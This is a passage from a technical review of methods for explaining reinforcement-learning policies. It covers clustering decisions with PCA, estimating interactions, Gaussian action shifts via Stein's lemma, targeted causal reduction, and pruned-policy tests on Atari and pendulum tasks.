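The formula gives a rough idea of the data required, although it assumes Gaussian numbers and memberships in recorded sets are zeros and ones. After standardising, two decisions that always occur together have ℓ = 1. The analyst needs more recorded sets than states to detect this pair at all. To raise cos²θ to 0.9, she needs about 19 sets per state, or 190,000 sets for 10,000 states. With 250 sets for the same 10,000 states, γ is 40, and she could begin to detect a group of perfectly linked decisions only if it contained at least eight.

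*PCA consistency in high dimension, low sample size context* (2009) examines the extreme case in which the number of variables grows while the number of observations stays small. The estimated principal component then almost always either approaches the true one or ends up nearly at right angles to it. An analyst might therefore get a cluster that looks well defined but is unrelated to the policy.

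Johnstone and Lu's remedy is to keep only the variables with the largest variances, find the components of that subset, and set small coefficients to zero. In a simulation with 2,048 variables and 1,024 observations, this reduced the average squared error to about one thirteenth of the standard method's, and the computing time from about 12 minutes to 75 seconds.

Setting small coefficients to zero would also suit rollouts, since the data would then determine the size of each cluster and η would be unnecessary. A state's variance depends heavily on how often the state appears in the recorded sets, so variance would not be a suitable way to choose states. It makes more sense to choose them by their single-decision effects, or to merge similar states with a coarser abstraction.

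*A Guide for Sparse PCA* lists unreliable coefficients and hard-to-interpret results among the main drawbacks of principal components. A simple check for both is to split the recorded sets in half at random and extract clusters from each half. If the clusters differ between the halves, the analyst should not interpret them.

### Signs and ties

The overall sign of a principal component is arbitrary. If (0.59, 0.59, 0.45, 0.33) is a component, so is (−0.59, −0.59, −0.45, −0.33), and software may return either. A negative coefficient therefore does not mean that a decision is harmful. Bro, Acar and Kolda (2008), in *Resolving the sign ambiguity in the singular value decomposition*, warn that the ambiguity can significantly affect the conclusions people draw, and propose a way to choose the sign.

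Levin and Chockler avoid the problem by using absolute values, but this discards useful information, since opposite signs within a component show that two decisions tend to replace each other. Two interchangeable decisions with coefficients 0.7 and −0.7 end up in the same cluster, just as two matching decisions with coefficients 0.7 and 0.7 would. To tell these cases apart, the analyst can check the relative signs or run the policy keeping only one decision at a time.

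Ties between components cause a different problem. *Seven confluence principles* explains that when two components have equal variance, any rotation of the two is equally valid. Suppose decisions A and B form one pair, E and F form another, and the pairs are equally strong and unrelated. The software might return one component for each pair, or it might just as well return a first component with coefficients of 0.5 for all four decisions and a second with 0.5 for A and B and −0.5 for E and F. A cluster of two could then contain A and E, which are unrelated. Exact ties are rare in real data, but when two variances are close, a little noise is enough to mix the components.

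### Regression with interaction terms

Principal component analysis finds the directions of greatest variance, but the analyst wants to know what affects the return. Kekić and colleagues therefore learn a summary of the rollout that is trained to explain the return. A simpler option is partial least squares, whose first component weights each variable by its covariance with the outcome. In the four-decision example, the weights are (0.68, 0.68, 0.27, 0), with zero for D. But these weights depend only on the effects of single decisions, so the method would miss a matching pair when each decision is kept half the time.

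To find such pairs, the analyst can estimate the interaction directly. Let *m*₁₁ be the mean outcome when the agent keeps both A and B, *m*₁₀ the mean when it keeps only A, *m*₀₁ the mean when it keeps only B, and *m*₀₀ the mean when it keeps neither. The interaction is

(*m*₁₁ − *m*₁₀) − (*m*₀₁ − *m*₀₀)

which is the effect of B when the agent keeps A, minus the effect of B when it does not. This too is a covariance in disguise. With independent draws and both states always reached, it equals the average of (*A* − *p*)(*B* − *p*)*Y* divided by *p*²(1 − *p*)², where *A* and *B* are 1 for a kept decision and 0 for a replaced one, and *Y* is the outcome.

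For the pairs in the earlier table, the interaction is 100 percentage points if the agent needs both decisions, −100 if either is enough, 200 if the decisions must match, and zero if the pair is irrelevant. A positive interaction therefore indicates partners, and a negative one indicates substitutes. In the four-decision example, a regression with terms for single decisions and pairs recovers the return exactly, with a coefficient of 1 for the product of A and B, 0.2 for C, and zero for every other term.

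Interacting decisions are hard to find because 10,000 states form about 50 million pairs. An analyst could shortlist the 50 states with the largest single effects, which form only 1,225 pairs. With a Bonferroni correction, an interaction then has to be about 4.1 standard errors from zero. At a replacement rate of 0.2, with 1,000 rollouts that reach both states and pass rates near one half, the standard error is about 10 points, so interactions above roughly 40 points would be detectable. But at a replacement rate of one half, matching pairs would not make the shortlist.

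Methods from language model research can search for larger combinations. *SPEX* (2025) hides random parts of a model's input, fits a simplified model to the outputs, and reads the important interactions from it. For 100 input features, it needs about 20,000 queries to find interactions of up to five features. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of queries about tenfold. It fits a series of small decision trees to the outputs, extracts the interactions from the trees, and keeps only the largest.

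Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with a lasso, a regression that sets most coefficients to zero, fitted only to single features. ProxySPEX predicted the model's outputs better, by about 15% to 25% on average. It also kept improving with more data after the lasso levelled off, which suggests that single-feature scores missed real effects. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) describes a related method, ProxySHAP. ProxySPEX approaches ProxySHAP's results as it keeps more of the smaller terms, but with much more computation.

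ProxySPEX is efficient because strong interactions in language models usually come with strong effects from their parts. In tests by Butler and colleagues, removing one feature from a top-ranked combination left another top-ranked combination more than 80% of the time. Nobody has shown that decisions in a policy follow this pattern. It fails when the outcome depends only on whether two decisions match and each option is chosen half the time, because neither decision then has an effect on its own. Trees that choose one split at a time could easily miss such a pair.

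These methods also need a lot of data. Butler and colleagues used between 2 and 8 times *n* log₂ *n* queries for *n* features, which is about 1,300 to 5,300 queries for 100 features and 270,000 to 1.1 million for 10,000. A query to a language model sets every feature, but a rollout sets only the decisions the agent reaches, so its data has missing entries. An analyst applying these methods to a policy therefore needs a shortlist of states that most rollouts visit, or a way to handle the missing entries.

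## Continuous actions and observations

An analyst can add random noise to a continuous value, such as a motor torque or a distance reading, instead of replacing it, and then regress the result on the noise. If the noise is Gaussian, the regression coefficient is also an average gradient, by Stein's lemma.

### Stein's lemma

Let *x* be the true value of one input, such as the distance to an obstacle. The analyst adds Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ, gives the policy the noisy value *a*, and records the output *f*(*a*). Stein's lemma states that

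Cov(*a*, *f*(*a*)) = σ² × average of *f*′(*a*)

where *f*′ is the slope of *f*. Dividing the covariance by σ² therefore gives the average slope over the noisy inputs.

The proof relies on the Gaussian density *p*(*a*) having slope −(*a* − *x*)*p*(*a*)/σ². The average of *f*′ is the integral of *f*′(*a*)*p*(*a*). Integration by parts moves the derivative from *f* to *p*, leaving the integral of *f*(*a*)(*a* − *x*)*p*(*a*)/σ², which is the covariance divided by σ². Other noise distributions give an average that weights some slopes more than others.

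With several inputs, the noise has a covariance matrix Σ, and the covariances between the inputs and the output form a vector. Multiplying this vector by Σ⁻¹ gives the average gradient. The full matrix is needed when the noises are correlated. Suppose two sensors measure the same distance, and the analyst gives their noises variance 1 and correlation 0.8 so that the readings stay plausible together. If the policy uses only the first sensor, with a slope of 2, the covariances are 2 and 1.6. Dividing each covariance by its noise variance would give the unused sensor a slope of 1.6, but multiplying the vector by Σ⁻¹ gives the correct slopes, 2 and 0.

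### A controller that brakes below 10 metres

A controller might output 1 (full braking) when an obstacle is less than 10 metres away and 0 (no braking) otherwise. At 11 metres, the slope of the output with respect to distance is zero, which suggests that distance doesn't matter, although the controller would brake fully if the obstacle were just over a metre closer.

When the added noise has a standard deviation of 2 metres, the controller brakes on 31% of the noisy readings. The covariance between reading and output is −0.70, and dividing it by the noise variance of 4 gives a sensitivity of about −0.18 per metre. This sensitivity depends on how much noise the analyst adds.

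| Standard deviation of noise | Share of readings that cause braking | Sensitivity per metre at 11 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | almost none | almost 0 |
| 0.5 m | 2% | −0.11 |
| 1 m | 16% | −0.24 |
| 2 m | 31% | −0.18 |
| 5 m | 42% | −0.08 |

The noise should be large enough to reach the threshold, but not so large that it blurs the threshold with distances irrelevant to the present situation. A sensible choice is the size of error or change that the analyst cares about, such as the sensor's known error.

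The lemma as usually stated also fails for this example. The controller's slope is zero everywhere except at exactly 10 metres, where it is undefined, so averaging slopes over any number of noisy readings gives zero, not −0.18. The version that Agarwal and colleagues cite requires the slope to exist almost everywhere and have a finite average size. The braking controller meets both conditions, but the equality fails because its output jumps. Even with a jump, the covariance divided by σ² equals the slope of the smoothed output, which is the output averaged over the noise, as a function of *x*. The covariance is therefore useful for explaining a policy that switches between discrete actions, while averaged gradients are not.

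Suppose instead that the controller eases the brakes off between 9.9 and 10.1 metres, with a slope of −5 per metre. The average slope at 11 metres is now −0.18, as the lemma requires. But only 3.5% of the noisy readings fall in the sloping part, so an average of 100 slopes has a standard error of about 0.09, compared with about 0.015 for the slope of a straight line fitted to 100 queries. So access to gradients doesn't always reduce the number of samples an analyst needs.

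The analyst can also add noise to an observation during a rollout and use the return as the response. Drawing new noise at each step measures the loss in return from a single misreading, which may be small if the next reading corrects it, while keeping one draw for the whole rollout measures the loss from a badly calibrated sensor.

### Local linear fits and averaged gradients

Explanation methods for classifiers use both kinds of estimate. LIME explains a single prediction by randomly changing the input, running the model on the changed inputs, and fitting a simple model to the outputs. Agarwal and colleagues study C-LIME, a version for continuous inputs that adds Gaussian noise and fits an ordinary linear model. It omits LIME's distance weighting, complexity penalty and default binning of inputs. SmoothGrad needs the model's gradients, which it averages over many noisy copies of the input.

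Their Theorem 1 states that the two methods have the same expected value, Σ⁻¹ times the covariance of input and output. For SmoothGrad this is Stein's lemma. For C-LIME it follows from setting the derivative of the squared error to zero, which gives Σ*w* = Cov(*a*, *f*(*a*)), where *w* is the vector of fitted slopes. The C-LIME result holds even for outputs with jumps, but the equality of the two methods does not, as the braking controller shows.

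Such fits often add a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared slopes, which replaces Σ with Σ + λ**I**, where **I** is the identity matrix. If every input has independent noise of variance σ², the penalty shrinks all the expected slopes by the same factor, σ²/(σ² + λ), so their ranking stays the same.

Agarwal and colleagues also prove upper bounds on how many samples each method needs to come within a given distance of its expected value. For *d* inputs and a permitted failure probability δ, the bound for averaged gradients grows in proportion to ln(*d*/δ), and the bound for the linear fit in proportion to *d* ln(*d*/δ). If δ is 0.05, going from 10 inputs to 1,000 multiplies the bound for averaged gradients by about 1.9 and the bound for the linear fit by about 187.

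One gradient computation returns a slope for every input, but one query returns a single number that depends on the noise in all *d* inputs. Suppose the output is the sum of 100 inputs, so every slope is 1. Estimating each slope from its own covariance, ignoring the other inputs, gives a standard error of about 0.1 from 10,000 queries. Fitting all 100 slopes together is much more accurate because the fit accounts for the other inputs' noise. In this exactly linear case, 101 queries would be enough to recover every slope without error.

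In practice the methods needed far fewer samples than the bounds suggest. Agarwal and colleagues explained small neural networks trained on synthetic data, on the finances of Polish companies and on online shopping sessions. The two methods gave nearly the same explanations after about 100 samples, although SmoothGrad still converged faster. But these networks had only 2, 15 and 11 inputs. Even the shrunken Atari images described earlier have 252 pixels, so a linear fit without a penalty would need at least 253 queries to have a unique solution.

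Both methods converged faster with less noise in these experiments, although the bound for the linear fit grows as σ approaches zero. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that this mismatch comes from their worst-case proof. A network is close to linear over a narrow range, so a few queries are enough to fit a line to its outputs well. Unlike those outputs, returns from rollouts also vary by chance, and this variation remains however small σ is.

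Less noise also makes the explanation less stable. Agarwal and colleagues derive a limit on how quickly the explanation can change between neighbouring inputs, equal to the largest gradient divided by 2σ. Their constant is slightly too small. For the function |*x*|, whose largest gradient is 1, the average gradient changes at a rate of 0.8/σ near zero, above their limit of 0.5/σ. The dependence on σ is right, though, so an analyst who wants similar explanations for similar inputs needs enough noise.

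### Shifting actions during a rollout

For actions, the analyst adds the noise after the policy has chosen. If the policy chooses action *A* at step *t*, she draws an action shift δ from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ, and the environment carries out *A* + δ. She repeats this at every step with a new draw and records the return *Y*. The coefficient for step *t* is

*b* = Cov(δ, *Y*)/σ²

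By Stein's lemma, this is the average rate at which the expected return changes with the action at that step. She doesn't need gradients of the policy or the simulator. This also works when the return jumps, for example when a racket just misses a ball, because *b* is then the slope of the smoothed return.

The coefficient reflects everything that happens after the shift, including the policy's own response. If a push to the left moves a robot off course and the policy corrects it at once, *b* will be close to zero. That value would be correct for this policy, although the same push might ruin a run by a policy that recovers badly.

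A single shift usually explains little of the variation in the return, so the standard error of *b* is approximately

sd(return)/(σ√*n*)

where *n* is the number of rollouts. Suppose the return has a standard deviation of 50 points, the shifts have a standard deviation of 0.2 units of torque, and the analyst runs 10,000 rollouts. The standard error is 50/(0.2 × 100) = 2.5 points per unit of torque. A coefficient of 10 would be four standard errors from zero, although a typical shift of 0.2 units changes the return by only 2 points. If she tests 75 steps, the Bonferroni correction requires about 3.4 standard errors, so this coefficient would still pass.

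Doubling σ halves the standard error, which would otherwise take four times as many rollouts. But larger shifts also change what the coefficient measures, because every other step in the rollout becomes noisier.

An action can matter even if its coefficient is zero. If the policy has chosen the best torque, a shift of δ in either direction lowers the return, say by 50δ² points. With σ = 0.2, the shifts lower the return by 2 points on average, but their covariance with it is exactly zero because positive and negative shifts lower it equally. The analyst can detect the effect by also regressing the return on δ². With the same 10,000 rollouts, the coefficient of −50 would have a standard error of about 9. A regression on δ alone is therefore best at finding actions that the policy could improve, and it can miss important actions that are already optimal.

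Opposite effects in different rollouts can also cancel. Suppose a push to the right adds 6 points per unit when a pendulum starts on one side and subtracts 6 when it starts on the other. If both starts are equally common, the overall coefficient is zero. The analyst can estimate a separate coefficient for each starting side, because the shifts cannot influence where a rollout starts. She should be wary of splitting the data by something that happened later, such as the direction of swing at step 50, because earlier shifts may have affected it. The split would then reintroduce the selection bias that random shifts are supposed to prevent.

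Many simulators also limit how large an action can be. If the motor's maximum torque is 2 and the policy outputs 1.9, a shift of 0.3 adds only 0.1. In the regression, the analyst should still use the full shift she drew, 0.3. The amount actually added depends on the policy's output, and therefore on the situation, so it is no longer random.

When the return is a sum of terms, each regression coefficient is the sum of the coefficients for those terms. The pendulum task that Kekić and colleagues use has penalties for angle, speed and torque. An analyst could regress each penalty on the shifts and learn, for instance, that a push steadies the pendulum but increases the torque penalty.

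### One summary cause

A list of coefficients shows which shifts would help, but not what the agent was doing when they helped. *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models* (Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve, 2023) describes a method that condenses a simulation into a single cause of one chosen outcome. The method was designed for scientific simulations, and later work applied it to policies. The paper's opening example is a set of weights joined by springs. Every weight moves in a complicated way, but the final horizontal speed of the system's centre of mass depends only on the horizontal forces summed over time.

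Targeted causal reduction looks for a similar summary automatically. One function, τ, combines the recorded variables into a number *Z*, the summary cause. Another function, ω, combines the shifts into the amount by which they should move *Z*. A simple model then connects *Z* to the outcome:

*Y* = α*Z* + β + noise

In this model, shifts can change the outcome only through *Z*. *Z* is Gaussian, and a set of shifts moves its mean by ω without changing its spread.

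To fit the functions, the analyst runs the simulation several times with the same pattern of shifts and computes *Z* and *Y* for each run. She compares their joint distribution with the one the simple model predicts for that pattern, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if two distributions are identical. The consistency loss is the average of this divergence over all the patterns, and training adjusts τ, ω and the simple model to make it small.

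One part of the loss is large if the shifts don't move *Z* as ω predicts, and the other is large if the relationship between *Z* and *Y* changes from one pattern of shifts to another. Because the exact divergence is hard to compute, Kekić and colleagues treat the distributions as Gaussian, so the loss depends only on means, variances and covariances.

The method shifts variables instead of fixing them at set values because fixing a variable cuts off the influence of everything before it. If an analyst fixed a robot's joint at 30 degrees at step 50, a change she made to that joint at step 20 could no longer affect the outcome through its position at step 50. With shifts, the effects of all the changes carry forward together.

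### The linear case is a regression

When the simulation and both functions are linear, ω gives the same information as an ordinary regression of the outcome on the shifts. Let **i** be the vector of shifts in a rollout. In a linear system, the mean outcome is a constant plus **b** · **i**, where **b** contains the effect of each shift. In the simple model, the mean outcome is a constant plus αω · **i**. If these two means are equal for every pattern of shifts, then αω = **b**.

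The regression gives the same vector. Because the shifts are random, they don't covary with anything else that affects the outcome, so Cov(**i**, *Y*) = Σ**b**, where Σ is now the covariance matrix of the shifts. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives **b**, so an analyst can find ω, up to scale, by least squares, without any training.

Suppose a rollout has three steps. The deviation at each step is half the previous deviation plus the new shift. The return is 4 times the final deviation, plus luck.

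| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the deviation in *Z* (τ) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Weight of the shift in ω | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Regression coefficient of the return on the shift | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Here α is 4, so the bottom row is 4 times the row above. All the weight in τ is on the last deviation, because the earlier ones affect the return only through it. A shift at any of the three steps changes the return, so the weight in ω is spread over all of them.

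The formula for τ printed in the paper's main uniqueness result is worth checking against the proof before use, because it has the influence of the outcome variables on one another where the algebra requires the influence of the causes on the outcome variables. In the three-step example, the printed formula would make every weight in τ zero.

Kekić and colleagues prove that the linear solution is unique, apart from its scale, if the simulation is linear with independent Gaussian noise, the outcome does not feed back into its causes, and the analyst shifts every variable that goes into *Z*. The analyst can either draw the shifts from a continuous distribution around zero or combine unshifted runs with at least as many independent patterns of shifts as there are variables.

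They also simulate a nonlinear system, in which a ball rolls in a landscape with two valleys until friction stops it in one of them. Random shifts change the ball's velocity at every time step, and the outcome is the valley where it stops. The learned weights are largest around the moment when the ball either crosses the hump between the valleys or falls back. The ball's position just before the end would predict the outcome better, but by then no small push can change the outcome. In another experiment, with four objects joined by springs, the method learned coefficients proportional to the objects' masses, as physics requires.

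### Nonlinear summaries of a policy

A linear summary can represent only whether higher values of a variable are better or worse on average, so it cannot capture a joint angle that is good in the middle of its range and bad at both ends. Kekić and colleagues therefore make τ and ω nonlinear and apply the method to policies. The shifts act on the actions, the outcome is the return, and *Z* combines the states and actions of the whole rollout.

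Kekić and colleagues build each function from small Gaussian bumps to keep the result readable. For each variable at each time step, a row of equally spaced bumps covers the range of values, and each bump has a weight. This gives a heat map for each variable, with time on one axis and value on the other, showing which values raise or lower *Z* at each step. For the pendulum, with 128 bumps for each of three variables at each of 200 steps, τ has about 77,000 weights. For the table-tennis robot, they used only 32 bumps per variable and step so that the model would fit in memory.

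The heat maps add up separate contributions from each variable at each step. An additive ω therefore cannot represent two shifts that help only in combination, such as a push at step 20 that helps only with another at step 40. Scores for single decisions have the same limitation. The τ map can partly compensate if the combination visibly changes a later state.

Nonlinear functions can also reduce the loss in unhelpful ways. Because the loss compares only means, variances and covariances, it can be low even when the values of *Z* form several separate clumps. To discourage this, Kekić and colleagues add a penalty based on the area between the cumulative distribution of *Z*, rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, and that of a standard Gaussian. In tests on small artificial systems, the penalty helped most when the shifts were weak compared with the system's own noise, and made little difference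 when they were stronger.

They also prove that an exact nonlinear solution is unique, apart from scale and an added constant, if these conditions hold:

- Noise and shifts add to the variables that go into *Z*, and the noise in those variables is independent of the noise in the rewards.
- The noise has a probability density whose Fourier transform is never zero, as with Gaussian noise.
- *Z* has some effect on the outcome.
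- The solution is exact for every possible shift of every variable that goes into *Z*.

The proof compares two solutions, which must predict the same mean outcome for every shift. The difference between their τ functions therefore averages to zero wherever the shifts centre the noise. Under the Fourier condition, this is possible only if the difference is zero.

The policy experiments don't meet these conditions. Kekić and colleagues shift only the actions, but *Z* also depends on states. The only randomness in the pendulum's simulated physics is its starting position, so its states have no noise once the start and the actions are given. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the pendulum heat maps are the only ones that fit. Kekić and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees cover a limited class of systems and that real data contain only a finite number of shifts. They also conjecture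 that infinitely many solutions can have zero loss if the shifts never fall in some region.

The synthetic test meets the conditions by design. It used ten random systems, each with nine causes and one outcome, for which the right answer could be calculated. Training on each system took roughly 48 hours and used ten million patterns of shifts with 1,024 samples per pattern, or about ten billion samples. The loss fell almost to zero, and the learned functions closely matched the true ones. This confirms that the training works when an exact answer exists and data are almost unlimited.

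### Two pendulum policies

In the pendulum task, the motor is too weak to lift the pendulum directly, so the policy has to swing it back and forth to build up speed. Kekić and colleagues trained two policies, A and B, and collected ten million rollouts of each.

The τ map for policy A distinguishes rollouts with high returns, in which the pendulum starts at the lower right and swings clockwise, from those with low returns, in which it starts at the lower left and swings counterclockwise. The task is symmetric and starts are equally likely on either side, so a perfect policy would do equally well in both directions. Kekić and colleagues checked the finding by comparing the average returns for the two sides, and the gap was much larger than the standard errors.

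The linear method missed this bias. Its weights for the first half of the rollout were unstable and had no clear pattern, probably because effects in opposite directions cancelled. The nonlinear method was useful here because it suggested comparing the two starting sides. Once someone thinks of that comparison, a table of average returns is enough to reveal the bias.

For policy B, the ω map indicated that more negative torque would raise the return. In the rollouts, the policy fails to hold the pendulum upright and lets it tip over in the positive direction, then pushes it through a full turn to bring it back up. More negative torque at the top would prevent this. The linear method gave the same result, so an ordinary regression on the shifts might have been enough.

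Kekić and colleagues say that negative torque helps most towards the end of the episode. But they shifted the torque only in the first 75 of the 200 steps, so the data contain no direct evidence about later shifts. The claim about ω can apply only to the end of those 75 steps, although the failure was visible in the rollouts.

### A table-tennis robot

The other task uses a simulated four-joint robot arm moved by air-powered artificial muscles. The policy adjusts the pressure in eight muscles to return balls to a target on the far side of the table. The reward comes at the end and depends on how close the ball lands to the target or, after a miss, how close the racket came to the ball. The data again consist of ten million rollouts.

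The map for the main swinging joint has high values for rollouts in which the arm swings back before the ball arrives and forward as it arrives, and low values for those in which the arm swings forward too early. The maps for the ball indicate that the robot has more trouble with balls that travel towards the outer edge of the table or bounce close to the net. Kekić and colleagues compared these results with 400 balls that the racket missed. More of them passed above the racket than below it, and more on the outer side than the inner.

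The linear method identified the moments just before and during contact as the most important, but it could not show which ball or joint positions were good at those moments.

These findings come from the τ maps, which provide weaker causal evidence than the ω maps. The ω maps are learned from random shifts, but the joint positions were not randomised. The τ map gives high values to a fairly high racket near contact. Raising the racket might improve the return, or the arm might reach that position more often when the ball is easy. To separate these explanations, an analyst could check whether shifts in muscle pressure that raise the racket also raise the return.

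Kekić and colleagues' method could also predict the return from padding in the data, without learning anything about the arm's movement. The method needs rollouts of equal length, so they fill each one up to 150 steps with zeros. A rollout usually ends between steps 90 and 100 if the racket hits the ball, and between steps 125 and 135 if it misses, so zeros at step 110 almost always mean a hit. The patterns in the swing occur before contact, so they don't depend directly on the zeros, but *Z* as a whole might. Removing all the steps after contact would show whether it does.

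Kekić and colleagues also say that policies that take images as input would need an extra step to turn pixels into meaningful variables. They suggest handling discrete actions, which cannot be shifted slightly, by perturbing the continuous quantities from which the policy samples them. That would require access to the policy's action probabilities or the parameters behind them, which an analyst with black-box access may not have.

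## Testing whether the explanation is right

Analysts can compute the true ranking of a policy's decisions only in very small environments, so in larger ones they can't check an estimated ranking against it. Pouget and colleagues check theirs indirectly, by testing whether a pruned policy that keeps only the top-ranked decisions still performs well, as it should if the ranking is right. McNamee and Chockler use the same test, as do Levin and Chockler.

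### Restoring decisions in order of rank

The test has six steps:

1. Rank every state that came up in the suite.
2. Begin with a policy that takes the default action in every state.
3. Restore the original policy's decisions in a small share of the states, starting from the top of the ranking.
4. Run this pruned policy many times and average its return. Pouget and colleagues use 100 runs for MiniGrid and CartPole and 50 for each Atari game.
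5. Express the average as a percentage of the original policy's return. For Atari games, first subtract the average score of random play from both.
6. Restore more states and repeat, until the original policy acts in every ranked state.

In Breakout, for example, the original policy averages 19.6 points and random play 1.4, so recovering 90% means averaging about 17.8.

Pouget and colleagues report two measures of how much of the original policy it takes to reach 90%. The first is the share of ranked states they had to restore. The second is the share of steps in which the original policy chose the action, which they can count only after the runs because it depends on where the agent goes. For comparison, they also restore states in random order.

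| Task | States restored, by rank | States restored, random order | Policy's share of steps, by rank | Policy's share of steps, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 31% | 65% | 22% | 69% |
| MiniGrid | 49% | 99% | 76% | 98% |
| Pong | 21% | 79% | 42% | 78% |
| Breakout | 10% | 100% | 54% | 99% |
| Krull | 75% | 99% | 35% | 98% |
| BattleZone | 30% | 86% | 84% | 84% |
| Phoenix | 30% | 92% | 97% | 92% |
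| StarGunner | 40% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

With 40% of the states restored in StarGunner, the original policy still chose 99% of the actions. The pruned policy was therefore almost the same as the original, and less of a simplification than the 40% figure suggests.

The two measures disagree because some states come up far more often than others. Suppose a suite covers 1,000 states. In normal play, 400 of them account for 99% of the steps, and the other 600 appeared only once or twice, after replacements took the agent off course. Restoring the 400 common states counts as 40% by states and 99% by steps. In Krull, by contrast, the pruned policy had 75% of the ranked states restored but used them in only 35% of its steps, so it must have spent most of its time in a few common states that ranked low, or in states the suite didn't cover.

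CartPole is the clearest success, with low figures on both measures. Some of the default actions there may have changed nothing, because the policy would have repeated its previous action anyway. An analyst should count how often that happens. Still, the random order required the original policy in 69% of steps, so the ranking contains information about which decisions matter.

The Atari results are much weaker when measured by steps than by states. Among the 17 games that reached 90% of the original performance, the median game needed the original policy in 40% of states but 91% of steps. In seven of these games, ranking the states reduced the share of steps needed by at most one percentage point compared with the random order, and in Phoenix the ranking needed five points more. At a target of 50%, BattleZone needed the original policy in 76% of steps with the ranking but only 42% with the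 random order.

Pouget and colleagues also write that pruned policies perform well while taking the default action in most states, "often 90% of the states", but by their 90% standard this happened only in Breakout.

In the six remaining Atari games (Alien, BankHeist, Boxing, ChopperCommand, RoadRunner and YarsRevenge), no pruned policy recovered 90% of the original performance, even with every ranked state restored. Pruned policies did reach 50% in all six except Alien and Boxing. They take the default action in any state that the suite never reached, which limited them to about 30% in Boxing.

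These failures show that the suite covered too few states, but they are weak evidence about the order of the ranking. An analyst should therefore run the policy with all ranked states restored before comparing rankings. If that version recovers only 60% of the return, she can compare how quickly each ranking approaches 60%. Pouget and colleagues also suggest letting the original policy act in unranked states. That would raise the return, but part of the recovery would then come from decisions the method never ranked.

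### Ranking states by how often they occur

An even simpler ranking ignores outcomes and puts the most frequently visited states first. Pouget and colleagues include it as a baseline, and it appears to do well when performance is measured against the number of states restored. This is expected, because if ten states account for 90 of the 100 steps in a run, restoring those ten puts the original policy in control of 90% of the steps, whether or not the decisions there matter.

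Measured by the number of steps that use the original policy, the frequency ranking does much worse, because it uses that policy as often as possible. Pouget and colleagues show this only in plotted curves, so their tables don't include the size of the gap or the number of games where it appears.

CartPole also provides evidence beyond the pruned-policy test. The pole spends most of its time near upright, but the fault-localisation scores are highest when it is close to falling. Pouget and colleagues then compared the trained policy with a weaker one, whose training they had stopped early and whose average return was 97 instead of 200. The two policies chose the same action in about 64% of all states and in 80% of the top-ranked tenth. They often disagreed in the most frequently visited tenth. Pouget and colleagues suggest that policies learn the most important decisions first. Either push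 may work when the pole is near upright, but only one will save it when it is about to fall, so even a mediocre policy has to learn that push.

### Rankings by causal effect and by cluster

McNamee and Chockler compared their causal ranking with fault localisation in twenty MiniGrid environments with lava. They acknowledge that pruned policies did about equally well overall with either ranking, but they prefer the causal score because it is more direct and easier to interpret.

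Their curves show averages over the twenty runs with standard errors, which makes small differences between two rankings hard to detect. Suppose the recovered return for each ranking has a standard deviation of 20 points across grids, and the two rankings' returns have a correlation of 0.9. If the analyst treats the two averages as independent, their difference has a standard error of 6.3 points. If she takes the difference within each grid and averages those differences, the standard error is 2 points, so she could detect a much smaller advantage.

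The test also does not match the causal score, which measures the effect of changing one action in an otherwise intact policy. If each of two turns can make up for the loss of the other, both score zero. A pruned policy would then drop both and miss the goal, even though both scores were correct. A low result can therefore mean that the analyst used the score for a purpose it doesn't suit.

Levin and Chockler restore whole clusters, starting with the highest-ranked, and compare three cluster rankings (from the plus suite, the minus suite and both together) with fault localisation, visit frequency and a random order. They plot results for two Atari games:

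| Game | By states restored | By steps in which the policy acts |
|---|---|---|
| Bowling | All three cluster rankings beat fault localisation, but visit frequency beats them | The minus-suite ranking roughly keeps up with visit frequency, reaching 80% of the return sooner and 95% later |
| Krull | All three beat fault localisation, and two of them roughly match visit frequency | The plus-suite ranking beats every other method |

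These results are read from plotted curves, without a table of values or error estimates. Levin and Chockler chose Bowling and Krull because the two games seemed to suit clustering best. They report that in many other Atari games, clustering beat either fault localisation or visit frequency but not both. The best cluster ranking, measured by steps, also differed between games, so an analyst would not have known in advance which to use.

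Clustering has another advantage in this comparison, because the trial runs used to order the clusters are themselves small pruned-policy tests, and the fault-localisation ranking gets no such runs. The comparison would be fairer if the ranking's top states were divided into groups of the same size and those groups were ordered by the return each recovers alone.

They infer from the Krull curves that the game has a set of decisions that matter little individually but a great deal together. This is plausible, but better ordering of the clusters could produce the same curves. Measuring the interactions directly, with the regression terms described earlier, would help distinguish the two explanations.

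### Where the curves flatter a ranking

Restoring more states can make a pruned policy perform worse. One restored decision can send the agent down a new path where the next decision is still a default, which makes the agent fail. Pouget and colleagues therefore plot the best performance achieved with at most a given share of states restored. If restoring 30% of the states recovers 70% of the return and restoring 35% recovers only 60%, they report 70% at both points.

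This is reasonable for someone who wants the simplest policy that works, since she would choose the smaller policy. But it hides evidence that would help explain the policy, because a drop in performance shows that the decision just restored depends on others.

Taking the best of several noisy results also overstates performance, because the highest result is probably partly luck. For fault localisation, Pouget and colleagues take the best of four scores at each point, but they try the random order only once. Suppose they evaluate ten pruned policies for each score, all 40 policies actually recover 80% of the return, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 5 points. The highest of the 40 estimates will average about 91%, enough to pass the 90% mark. If ten policies from a random order also recover 80%, the highest of their estimates will average about 88%.

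IceHockey may be an example. Restoring states in ranked order brought a pruned policy to 90% once 65% of the states were restored. Restoring them in random order never reached 90%, even though both orders produce the same policy once all the ranked states are restored. Either restoring some of the decisions lowered the score, or the ranked version reached 90% by chance. Chance is a serious possibility because the original policy scores 0.2 and random play −2.0, so one goal is worth about 45 percentage points. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one goal, an average over 50 runs has a standard error of about 6 points.

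The pruned-policy test also shows only whether the top-ranked decisions are enough, not whether the policy needs them. If either of two decisions leads to success, keeping the top-ranked one recovers the full return, but replacing it in the intact policy changes nothing. To test whether the policy needs the top-ranked decisions, an engineer can replace them, keep everything else, and check whether the return falls faster than when she replaces decisions at random in the same number of steps.

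### What people do with a ranked list

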